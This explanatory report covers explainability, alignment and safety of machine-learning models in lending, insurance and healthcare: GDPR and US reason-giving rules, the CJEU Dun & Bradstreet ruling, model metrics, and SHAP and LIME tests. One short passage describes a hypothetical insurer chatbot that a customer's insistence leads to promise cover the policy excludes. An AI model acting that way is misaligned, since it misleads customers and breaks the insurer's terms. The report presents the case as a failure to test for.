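# Explainability, alignment and safety of machine learning in banking, insurance and healthcare

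## What explainability, alignment and safety mean in banks, insurers and hospitals

Machine learning software finds statistical patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks use it to estimate whether a borrower will repay, insurers to price policies and assess claims, and hospitals to warn staff about patients whose condition may worsen. The law often requires these organizations to justify their decisions, and a prediction alone is not a justification. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a person a correct and useful account of why a model produced a particular output. Alignment is agreement between a system's objectives or predictions and the aims of its users, the law and the people affected. Safety means keeping the likelihood and size of harm acceptably low, including when the system fails.

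### One refused loan and the people who must account for it

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, uses a lending scenario. A bank trains a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict a risk score for each applicant. The bank lends if the score is below 0.5 and refuses otherwise. The model was right on 81.5% of test cases, so some refusals will be mistakes.

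A refused applicant needs to know which facts counted against them, whether those facts are correct and what they could change. US law covers part of this by requiring creditors to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Under the official interpretation, as set out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the reasons may relate only to factors that the model actually scored, and the creditor must include every factor that was a principal reason. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor hurt the application.

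The loan officer has to justify the decision to the applicant, and needs reasons that match recognizable items in the credit record. The independent validator, who checks the model separately from its developers, cares less about this applicant than about whether the method is sound and where it fails. The supervisor needs documentation good enough to assess why the model made specific predictions and whether the bank is following the rules. The board has ultimate responsibility, so it needs to understand the consequences and limits of the model's outputs. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, call an account of one output a local explanation and an account of the model's overall behavior a global one. Customers mostly want local explanations, while validators and regulators want global ones.

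If an insurer denies a claim, the policyholder needs to know why in enough detail to dispute the decision, and the claims handler needs to see which facts in the file led to it. The insurer's validators, board and supervisor need evidence from many claims that denials follow the policy terms.

A nurse who receives an alert that a patient may be deteriorating needs to see which measurements triggered it while there is still time to check them. The patient needs someone who can explain why the treatment changed. The hospital's reviewers, its board and the regulator need to know how many alerts are correct on the hospital's own wards and how many deteriorating patients the system misses.

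These needs shape the platform a model runs on. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment fraud system in which compliance officers need tamper-evident logs to reconstruct any blocked payment later. Analysts need explanations that help them override wrong flags, and data scientists need to see when the importance of an input starts to shift. The system has 200 milliseconds to prepare the inputs, compute a score from 250 decision trees and produce an explanation. An explanation method that takes a second is too slow to use during the payment, however accurate it is, so the platform would have to run it afterwards.

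### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read and check its whole calculation. Examples include a small decision tree, whose if-then branches anyone can follow, and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at once, so a tree with several hundred branches is barely interpretable in practice, even though each branch is simple.

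Larger models need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Some methods give a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. SHAP calculates these shares with a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. LIME changes the inputs slightly, measures how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. All of these methods describe the model from outside and can describe it incorrectly.

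"Explainability" and "interpretability" have no settled definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it got there. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency NIST, reverses these definitions. A policy that only requires an "explainable" model is therefore ambiguous. A testable policy would require the explanation to match what the model computed, which is called faithfulness, and to help the person who receives it do their task better.

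An explanation can be faithful without being useful. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, ran an online experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority with 8,860 adults. Each participant judged five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong, using one randomly assigned type of explanation. The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, along with the data's source and the average for past applicants. Other groups saw which factors the algorithm used and how much each mattered, and one of them also saw the exact decision rule.

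The control group judged 82% of the decisions correctly. The other groups scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower, yet felt more confident that they could challenge a mistake. Nearly all of this gap came from cases where the algorithm's logic was wrong. When it had ignored relevant information, such as an income of £280,000, 51% of the control group challenged the refusal, compared with about 31% of those who saw the decision rule. More than 90% of every group caught the error when it was a wrong entry in the data. The algorithm was simplified and the applicants were imaginary, so the percentages may not apply to a real bank. Still, the experiment shows that a lender has to test its explanations on people, and that asking them whether they feel informed is a poor substitute for such a test.

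In the US, software that supports diagnosis or treatment can stay outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices if it meets several criteria. One, reproduced in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, is dated January 29, 2026. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review reports that FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. That seems right, because a doctor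 with only two minutes may be unable to review the evidence even if all of it is on the screen.

### Alignment for a score and for a chatbot

Developers decide what a predictive model's output means when they choose the outcome to train it on. Belton and colleagues trained their algorithm to predict whether a borrower would miss a scheduled payment within twelve months. By that measure, a customer who pays one month late and then repays in full with interest is a failure, even though the lender may consider them a good customer. Testing alignment here means comparing the predicted outcome with the one that matters to the lender and the applicant and under the law, separately for different groups of people. Making the model more accurate does not fix a mismatch, because it only improves predictions of the wrong outcome.

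A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, follows instructions, and its replies can't be checked against a single outcome. It draws each piece of text at random from the likely continuations, so the same question can bring different answers, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out. Alignment then means that the system does what the bank and the customer intended, including on requests that nobody listed in advance, and declines what the law or the bank forbids. For example, an insurer's assistant is misaligned if a customer's insistence leads it to promise cover that the policy excludes, even if the reply is well written. Testers have to try many instructions, repeat them and judge the replies, and a good result on one kind of request is limited evidence about another.

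### From inputs to a score, and from a score to a decision

A predictive model combines its inputs into a score. In logistic regression, one of the oldest methods, it multiplies each input x by a weight b that it learned from past cases, adds the results to a constant a and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

More complex models replace the sum with a calculation that is harder to follow, but they also produce a score, and people set the threshold that turns it into a decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for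 each one on a malignant tumor, and so treating the benefit of a correct operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. In general, a threshold t implies that a false alarm does t/(1−t) times as much harm as a correct alarm does good. When clinicians from different countries discussed which thresholds were reasonable, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%, and there is no statistical way to choose among them. By the same formula, if the bank's scores are true probabilities, its threshold of 0.5 implies that turning away a good borrower does as much harm as lending to a bad one, which many lenders would dispute.

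Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, with these results at the 10% threshold:

| | Malignant tumor | Benign tumor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Score below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are real cases, here 414 of 578, or 72%. For a patient who has just been flagged, the relevant figure is the positive predictive value, because nobody yet knows whether she is one of the 434 real cases.

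AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumor has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. ADNEX reached 0.91. It did less well on calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. There were 23% more malignant tumors than its probabilities implied. AUC does not measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every score by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but put every woman below the threshold for advanced surgery.

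None of these figures shows that a model improves decisions. The paper recommends measuring that with net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by t/(1−t), where t is the decision threshold, all divided by the number of patients. ADNEX scores 0.44, and giving all 894 women advanced surgery scores 0.43, so the model's advantage at this threshold is much smaller than its AUC of 0.91 might suggest.

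### Stability and reliability

A model is reliable if it continues to perform well in the place, at the time and on the people for which an organization uses it. Suppose a clinic adopted ADNEX, and one in ten tumors there was malignant, compared with nearly half in the test, but nothing else differed. Sensitivity and AUC would stay the same because they depend only on how scores are distributed within each outcome group, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains. But among 1,000 women, the model would flag about 95 of the 100 malignant tumors and 321 of the 900 benign ones, so the positive predictive value would fall from 72% to 23%. In practice, patients usually differ between hospitals in other ways too. Drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation that the model predicts, can do similar damage even if the model stays at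 the same hospital.

Stability is a narrower property. It means that outputs and explanations stay nearly the same when the model is retrained or when the input changes in small or irrelevant ways. A model that gave every applicant a score of 0.3 would be stable but useless. Accuracy also does not guarantee stability, since two versions of a credit model can be equally accurate overall and still reject different applicants.

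Explanations can also depend on which credit profiles the analyst compares an applicant with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes an applicant whose leading reason for refusal changes with the comparison profiles, although the applicant's record and the model stay the same. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that the US interpretation gives two example methods for choosing reasons. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark, and the other with all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could apparently both comply and still give the same person different main reasons.

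### What finance professionals put first

In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) asked 20 people to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their ranking. The interviews took place between April and November 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten participants worked at banks, four of them at the same one. Five came from AI vendors, two from consultancies, two from development banks and one from an electronic money issuer.

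The study concludes that accuracy and compliance are "hygiene factors", conditions that a system must meet before anyone considers its other merits. Ease of understanding is the "gateway to adoption", and cost and speed set practical limits. One participant, who certifies AI systems, called financial services "regulated to death" and said that a system without explainability would not get approval. A developer recalled showing SHAP plots to a business team used to regression coefficients. The team could not follow the plots, so he had to translate them by hand into categories it recognized.

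Participants meant different things by "accuracy" depending on the model. For credit scoring and anti-money-laundering models, they meant few false positives and negatives and steady performance over time. For language models, they meant that an answer came from the source document. A bank that puts accuracy first may therefore need two unrelated sets of tests.

The sample supports claims about how practitioners reason and the obstacles they face, but not about what share of banks share their views. Evite and colleagues found participants through their own research network, social media and referrals, and most of the institutions were European. The researchers also deliberately ran no statistics on the rankings. The individual answers are more mixed than the conclusion. One participant ranked compliance last because the tool already restricted what information it gave out, and another regarded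 accuracy as a "solved problem" because permitted models are so predictable. The participants' statements about regulators need separate checking. Two said that European authorities do not allow black-box models in decision-making, whereas Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital, and that some authorities are becoming more permissive.

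### Safety and the level of acceptable risk

Calling accuracy a precondition leaves open how much error is tolerable. Safety engineers judge error by the harm it causes, which depends on how people use a model's output. NIST adopts a standard under which a system must not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Defining the conditions makes the requirement testable, since engineers have to state where the system will run, how it might fail and what happens if it does. For opaque financial models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest frequent stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers that automatically halt a model in extreme situations.

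Some risk always remains. UK safety regulation requires duty holders to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefit. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, turn this into a calculation. They define model risk as the expected impact of wrong or misused outputs. For each situation s and each output o, they multiply the probability of the situation, the probability of that output in that situation and the resulting cost, and then add everything up:

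R = Σ P(s) × P(o | s) × C(o, s)

Their example is a model that looks for flaws in X-ray images of welds. They compare human inspection, full automation and a mixed approach in which an inspector sees only the welds that the model flags for the more serious flaws. For a sound weld, human inspection costs £350, full automation £93 and the mixed approach £44. For a cracked weld the order reverses, with human inspection at £1,350, full automation at £3,156 and the mixed approach at £3,441. In testing, the model passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound, and a failure from a missed crack can cost tens of thousands of pounds. If the three types of flaw are equally common, the mixed approach is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

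The same method estimates how much further testing is worth. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, a flaw in which metal is missing from the joint, removing all uncertainty about the model's error rates would be worth up to £5,107. If testing costs more than that, Di Francesco and colleagues consider it a poor investment and the model risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

This break-even rule is more lenient than the authors' own definition, because a cost can exceed a benefit without being disproportionate to it. The comparison also assumes an inspector who never makes mistakes, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Anyone applying the method to lending or medicine must also decide whose losses to count. A bank pays for extra testing, but a wrongly refused applicant bears much of the loss from the error, so a bank that counted only its own losses would stop testing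 too soon.

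## A refused phone contract and the duty to explain a credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which indicated that she was not creditworthy enough. She tried to find out why, and her case eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on February 27, explains what a company must tell people about the logic of an automated decision.

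Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

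In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If only the lender's decision counted, the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the lender could not give one because it generally does not have the information.

### What the company told CK

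Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that the company had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected the rest. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken Article 15 by failing to give CK meaningful information, or at least properly explain why it could not.

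That decision became final, but CK still got nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had provided no further information since the ruling. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court. The judges there had to decide exactly what the company should hand over, so they appointed an expert, who proposed this minimum:

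- the personal data that the company had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for example, if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points)

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, so the company would have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an advisory opinion to the Court, adds that the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, not anonymized. This would have exposed other people's data to CK.

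The Vienna court had good reason to want the information CK received to be checked. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. At least one of the two had to be wrong or incomplete. The judges feared that the right of access would be useless if customers could not verify what they were told, because companies could supply incorrect information.

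### What the Court required

The CJEU held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" in effect means that the explanation must be faithful as well as clear.

The Court reached this result partly by comparing translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR emphasize usefulness, the Romanian version relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions importance. The English and German words can refer to both the intelligibility and the value of the information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also considered the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision. They cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore recognized a genuine right to an explanation. Academic lawyers had argued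 about this for years, and Richard de la Tour cites a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi whose title states that no such right exists in the GDPR.

The Court held that a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert had taken nearly the opposite view, that CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula and the rules for assigning values. The Court also held that a company must explain even a complicated system well enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Richard de la Tour would also have asked for the method, the criteria and their weights.

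The Court then suggested a simpler option for profiling like CK's. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Companies should be careful about treating this as a safe harbor, because the Court said only that the national judges "could" accept it. It is also in some tension with the rest of the judgment, because an explanation like "We would have accepted you if your income had been €200 higher" links an input to a result but doesn't explain much of the procedure in between.

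The judgment is weaker on verification. Richard de la Tour wanted people to receive enough information to check that it was accurate and that the stated method led to the result. The Court did not adopt that test, but it did address the contradiction in CK's case. If the company had withheld the profile it sent to the phone operator, CK could obtain it under her right of access. The company also had to explain how it produced that profile and why the result differed from the one based on "equal weighting".

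This helps CK because the two results visibly conflict. Someone who received a false explanation that fit the refusal would notice nothing wrong. To discover the error, they would have to persuade an authority or a court to examine the model. CK needed more than five years after her first court victory to learn what the standard was, and the CJEU still left the Vienna court to decide what she should receive.

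### When a person makes the final decision

The right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank whose loan officers actually weigh each case can argue that the right doesn't apply to its decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

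The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not systems that detect financial fraud, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Fully automated refusals should therefore remain mostly a matter for the GDPR, while Article 86 will matter most when an employee decides with the help of a score. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer groups, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. This reading is sensible, although the article does not state that purpose.

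The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since the general start date of August 2, 2026.

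However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and legislators have postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) states that the high-risk obligations will apply to systems already on the market before December 2, 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A bank might therefore keep an old scoring model outside these rules for years by leaving its design unchanged. December 2027 is probably the more realistic date for Article 86 to start affecting lenders, but an applicant could reasonably argue that the right already exists.

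### The American duty to give reasons

In the US, an applicant can learn why a lender refused without starting a dispute. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. The creditor cannot give only a failure to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score as the reason.

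Creditors have to explain less than in Europe, because they need not say how a factor hurt the application. "Too many recent credit inquiries" can be a sufficient reason, even if the creditor never tells the applicant how many would have been acceptable.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a creditor cannot excuse missing or vague reasons by pointing to the opacity of its own algorithm. In 2023 it added that a creditor may not tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons for refusal, if the real reason is something else. For example, if a model counts certain purchases against an applicant, "purchasing history" is probably too vague. The circulars interpret the regulation and do not create the duty, so creditors would have to give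 specific reasons even without them.

The bureau changed Regulation B in 2026, and a lawsuit filed in October 2026 challenges the changes. The November 2025 proposal for these changes dealt with discrimination claims based on a policy's statistical effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It did not include changes to the duty to state reasons.

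Colorado's 2024 AI law went beyond the federal model and covered lending, insurance and healthcare, among other fields. The original version entitled people who received an adverse decision to the principal reasons for it, including how and how much the AI system contributed, and to a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. Legislators have since amended the law, and the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

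### One refusal explained in three ways

An invented example shows how the European and American standards differ. A lender estimates the probability p that an applicant will miss payments, using three facts: the percentage of card limits used (u), the number of payments missed in the past year (m) and the number of years at the current address (y). It refuses anyone with a p of 0.25 or more. One applicant uses 80% of her limits, missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years.

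The lender could send her the formula:

> We calculated p = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4 + 0.03u + 0.7m − 0.1y)). Your result was 0.38. We refuse applications at 0.25 or above.

It could rank its reasons:

> We refused your application for these reasons, most important first: missed payments in the past year, high use of your card limits and a short time at your current address.

Or it could give her a counterfactual:

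> We would have approved your application if you had used 60% of your card limits instead of 80%, or if you had missed one payment instead of two.

The letter with the formula is the most complete of the three, and the only one that lets an applicant check the result herself with a calculator. But it would probably fail the legal requirements in both the EU and the US. The CJEU does not accept a complex formula on its own, and although this one is short, most applicants could not understand it. In the US, the lender must give the principal reasons, but this letter leaves the applicant to work them out. A real model might combine hundreds of decision trees, and then even a mathematician would struggle to extract the reasons by hand.

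The ranked reasons suit the American rule if they are the factors that mattered most. The ranking comes from comparing the applicant with an average applicant who uses 45% of her credit limits, has missed 0.2 payments and has spent eight years at her address. The differences increase the sum inside the formula by 1.26 for missed payments, 1.05 for card use and 0.5 for time at the address. It is less clear that the letter would be enough in Europe. It names all the data the lender used only because this model has three inputs. With 50, a short list would leave out most of the data, and the applicant would still not know how the lender combined them.

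A European court could accept the counterfactual, since it shows how different data would have changed the result. With card use at 60%, p falls just below 0.25, and with one missed payment it falls to 0.23. But the letter does not mention the applicant's address, so it would break the American rule if the address was one of the principal reasons for the refusal.

The lender could truthfully add that the applicant would also have been approved if she had lived at her address for nine years, but this doesn't help someone who needs a loan this month. She cannot undo a missed payment either. The most useful counterfactual concerns something the applicant can change, which may not be the factor that counted most against her.

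A lender that operates in both markets could probably combine the approaches in one letter. The letter would list the data used, rank the principal reasons, describe the method in a sentence or two and add a counterfactual about something the applicant can control. Listing the data could also help applicants notice what the model had ignored, as it did in the UK experiment by Belton and colleagues. The accuracy of the reasons would still depend on the method that computes them.

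### Secrecy and gaming

Credit agencies object that detailed explanations would give away a valuable product. SCHUFA told the applicant in its case her score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. Dun & Bradstreet made a similar argument, which had some support in Austrian law. Richard de la Tour reports that Austria's Supreme Court treats profiling algorithms as trade secrets in its case law. An Austrian statute also generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

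The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the expert's 25 comparison cases. The authority or court can limit disclosure to part of the information, but secrecy should not be a reason to withhold all of it.

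Richard de la Tour expects few serious conflicts, because he thinks people are not entitled to technical details they could not understand anyway. That seems right for a single explanation. But as the Vienna court had pointed out, the procedure may mean that the customer never sees the details and so cannot check or contest them. She has to trust the authority or the judges to do it for her, and they may need their own expert.

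The secrecy argument is stronger against disclosing many counterfactuals. In the invented example, the applicant would have got the loan if her card use had been 20 percentage points lower or if she had lived at her address six years longer. A competitor who knew both facts could work out that the lender gives one year at an address about the same weight as 3.3 percentage points of card use. Real models are more complicated, but someone who collected enough letters could approximate one. This is a reason to limit the number of counterfactuals per refusal, but not to withhold all of them.

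The other common objection is that applicants will game the model once they know what raises their score. The applicant in the example could do this by persuading her card company to raise her limits by a third. Her card use would fall from 80% to 60% and the lender would approve her, although she would owe as much as before.

However, many changes that an explanation encourages also benefit the lender. An applicant who repays part of her card debt or starts paying on time is likely to be a safer borrower. Where a factor is easy to manipulate, secrecy offers limited protection, because brokers and experienced borrowers can discover it by trial and error. The lender would do better to replace the factor, for instance by measuring the debt itself instead of the share of the credit limit used. US creditors have had to give reasons since the 1970s, and credit scoring has remained workable. Gaming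 is a more convincing worry in fraud detection, where the people under investigation are trying to avoid discovery.

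## Testing whether explanations of credit models are accurate and stable

A lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs needs software to work out which of them led to a refusal. The software always produces reasons, but neither the applicant nor the loan officer can tell from reading them whether they are correct. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested such software on real US credit records. Stanford researchers carried out the study with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, which published the first version in April 2022. Testing was somewhat urgent because, in a circular that year, the CFPB told creditors to validate any method that approximates a complex model but did not specify how.

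Most of the tools in the study used SHAP or LIME, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing how these methods work.

### How SHAP divides a score among the inputs

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the game-theory formula behind SHAP in 1953. In a lending model, the inputs are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and that of a reference group. The calculation starts from a reference applicant and swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the score when its turn comes. This change can depend on the order, so Shapley averages over every possible order. For input i, the result is:

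φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference group's. The fraction is the share of all n! orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The inputs in S can be arranged in |S|! ways, and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

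Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole gap, two inputs that always have the same effect get equal shares, and an input that never has an effect gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two models.

An invented lender predicts the risk of default, in percent, like this:

risk = 4 + 0.1u + 3m + 2q + 0.1um

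The inputs are the percentage of card limits used (u), the number of missed payments (m) and the number of recent credit applications (q). The last term is an interaction, which makes heavy card use count for more if the person has also missed payments. The lender refuses anyone with a risk of 20% or more. One applicant uses 80% of her limits, missed two payments and made three applications, so her risk is 40%. The average applicant uses 40%, missed no payments and made one application, which gives a risk of 10%. SHAP has to divide the gap of 30 percentage points:

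| Order in which the values change | Card use | Missed payments | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use, missed payments, applications | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Card use, applications, missed payments | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Missed payments, card use, applications | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Missed payments, applications, card use | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Applications, card use, missed payments | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Applications, missed payments, card use | 12 | 14 | 4 |
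| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 18 | 4 |

Card use adds 4 points if it changes first, because the reference applicant has no missed payments for it to interact with, and 12 points if it changes after missed payments. Averaging the two splits the interaction effect between the inputs, and missed payments then rank as the main reason for the refusal.

If the lender instead compares her with people who only just passed, card use becomes the leading reason. A typical member of this group uses 30% of their limits, missed one payment and made three applications. Their risk is 19%, which is 21 points lower than hers. Card use adds 10 points if it changes before missed payments and 15 if it changes after, so its share is the average, 12.5. Missed payments add 6 or 11, for a share of 8.5. Applications add nothing because she made the same number as the group.

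US rules accept both comparisons, so a lender should choose its reference group in advance and record the choice. Otherwise it could pick whichever group produces the most convenient reasons.

These examples use a single typical person for each group, whereas SHAP averages over many people. With hundreds of inputs, there are too many sets of inputs to go through, so for most models the software only estimates the SHAP values. Mixing one person's inputs with another's can also produce impossible profiles, such as someone who has no credit card but uses 80% of their card limits. The model's output for such a profile still counts toward the average.

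### How LIME fits a simple model near one applicant

LIME fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, without needing a reference group. The copies most like the original count most in the fit. The simple model is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation.

For the applicant above, LIME would estimate that her risk rises by about 0.3 points for each extra percentage point of card use, 11 points for each missed payment and 2 points for each application. These figures show how small changes would affect her risk, while SHAP values show why her risk differs from other people's. To rank the inputs, someone still has to decide how many percentage points of card use are equivalent to one missed payment.

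This invented model is nearly a straight line around any one applicant, which suits LIME. The output of a model made of decision trees changes in steps, so LIME's explanation can depend heavily on how much the copies differ from the original. LIME reports how closely its simple model matches the real one, and a lender could use that figure to reject poor explanations.

### What the FinRegLab and Stanford study tested

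The researchers used records from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus on about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether a person would go bankrupt or default seriously on any credit card within two years of opening the new account. About 15% of the people whose outcome was known went bankrupt or defaulted seriously in that time.

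The team built two relatively simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, with 44 inputs each. It also built two complex ones, a larger neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, with all 652 inputs. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.820 for the logistic regression.

Seven companies took part in the wider project, and five of them submitted tools for this test. The researchers added four more based on free software. Each tool had to produce four reasons for each of 3,000 refusals. An application counted as refused if the boosted trees predicted a default risk above 10%. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME.

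Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues designed two indirect tests. In the first, they searched for the person most similar to the refused applicant on the four named inputs. If the model accepted this "nearest neighbor", something other than those four inputs must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four inputs, in a favorable direction where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests on randomly chosen inputs.

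| | Complex models: neighbors accepted | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: neighbors accepted | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by how much each input raised the risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random inputs | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the four SHAP tools in the first row did far better than LIME, which was barely better than chance. But a small programming choice can undo much of the benefit of choosing a good method. The other two SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, and with one of them the model accepted 24% of the neighbors. This is probably because a ranking that ignores direction can list a strength, such as a long credit history, among the reasons for a refusal.

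LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where it reversed more refusals than SHAP. This fits how LIME works, because it explains each decision with a weighted sum, which approximates a logistic regression well near any one applicant.

A tool can pass the nearest-neighbor test even if it names the wrong input. Suppose the model refused someone because of payments 60 days late, but the tool named payments 90 days late. People who match the applicant on 90-day late payments will often match on 60-day ones too, so the model will refuse most of them and the tool will pass. The other test offers some protection against this. Blattner and colleagues repeated it with the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones, and the inputs named by the SHAP tools in the first row always lowered the risk by more than these substitutes did. Still, the study can only rank tools against each other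 and against chance. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot show that any tool found the right reasons.

### Good tools that name different reasons

Even the best tools often gave different reasons. When two of the four successful SHAP tools explained the same refusal by the same complex model, they shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons. For two LIME tools, the average was 0.3.

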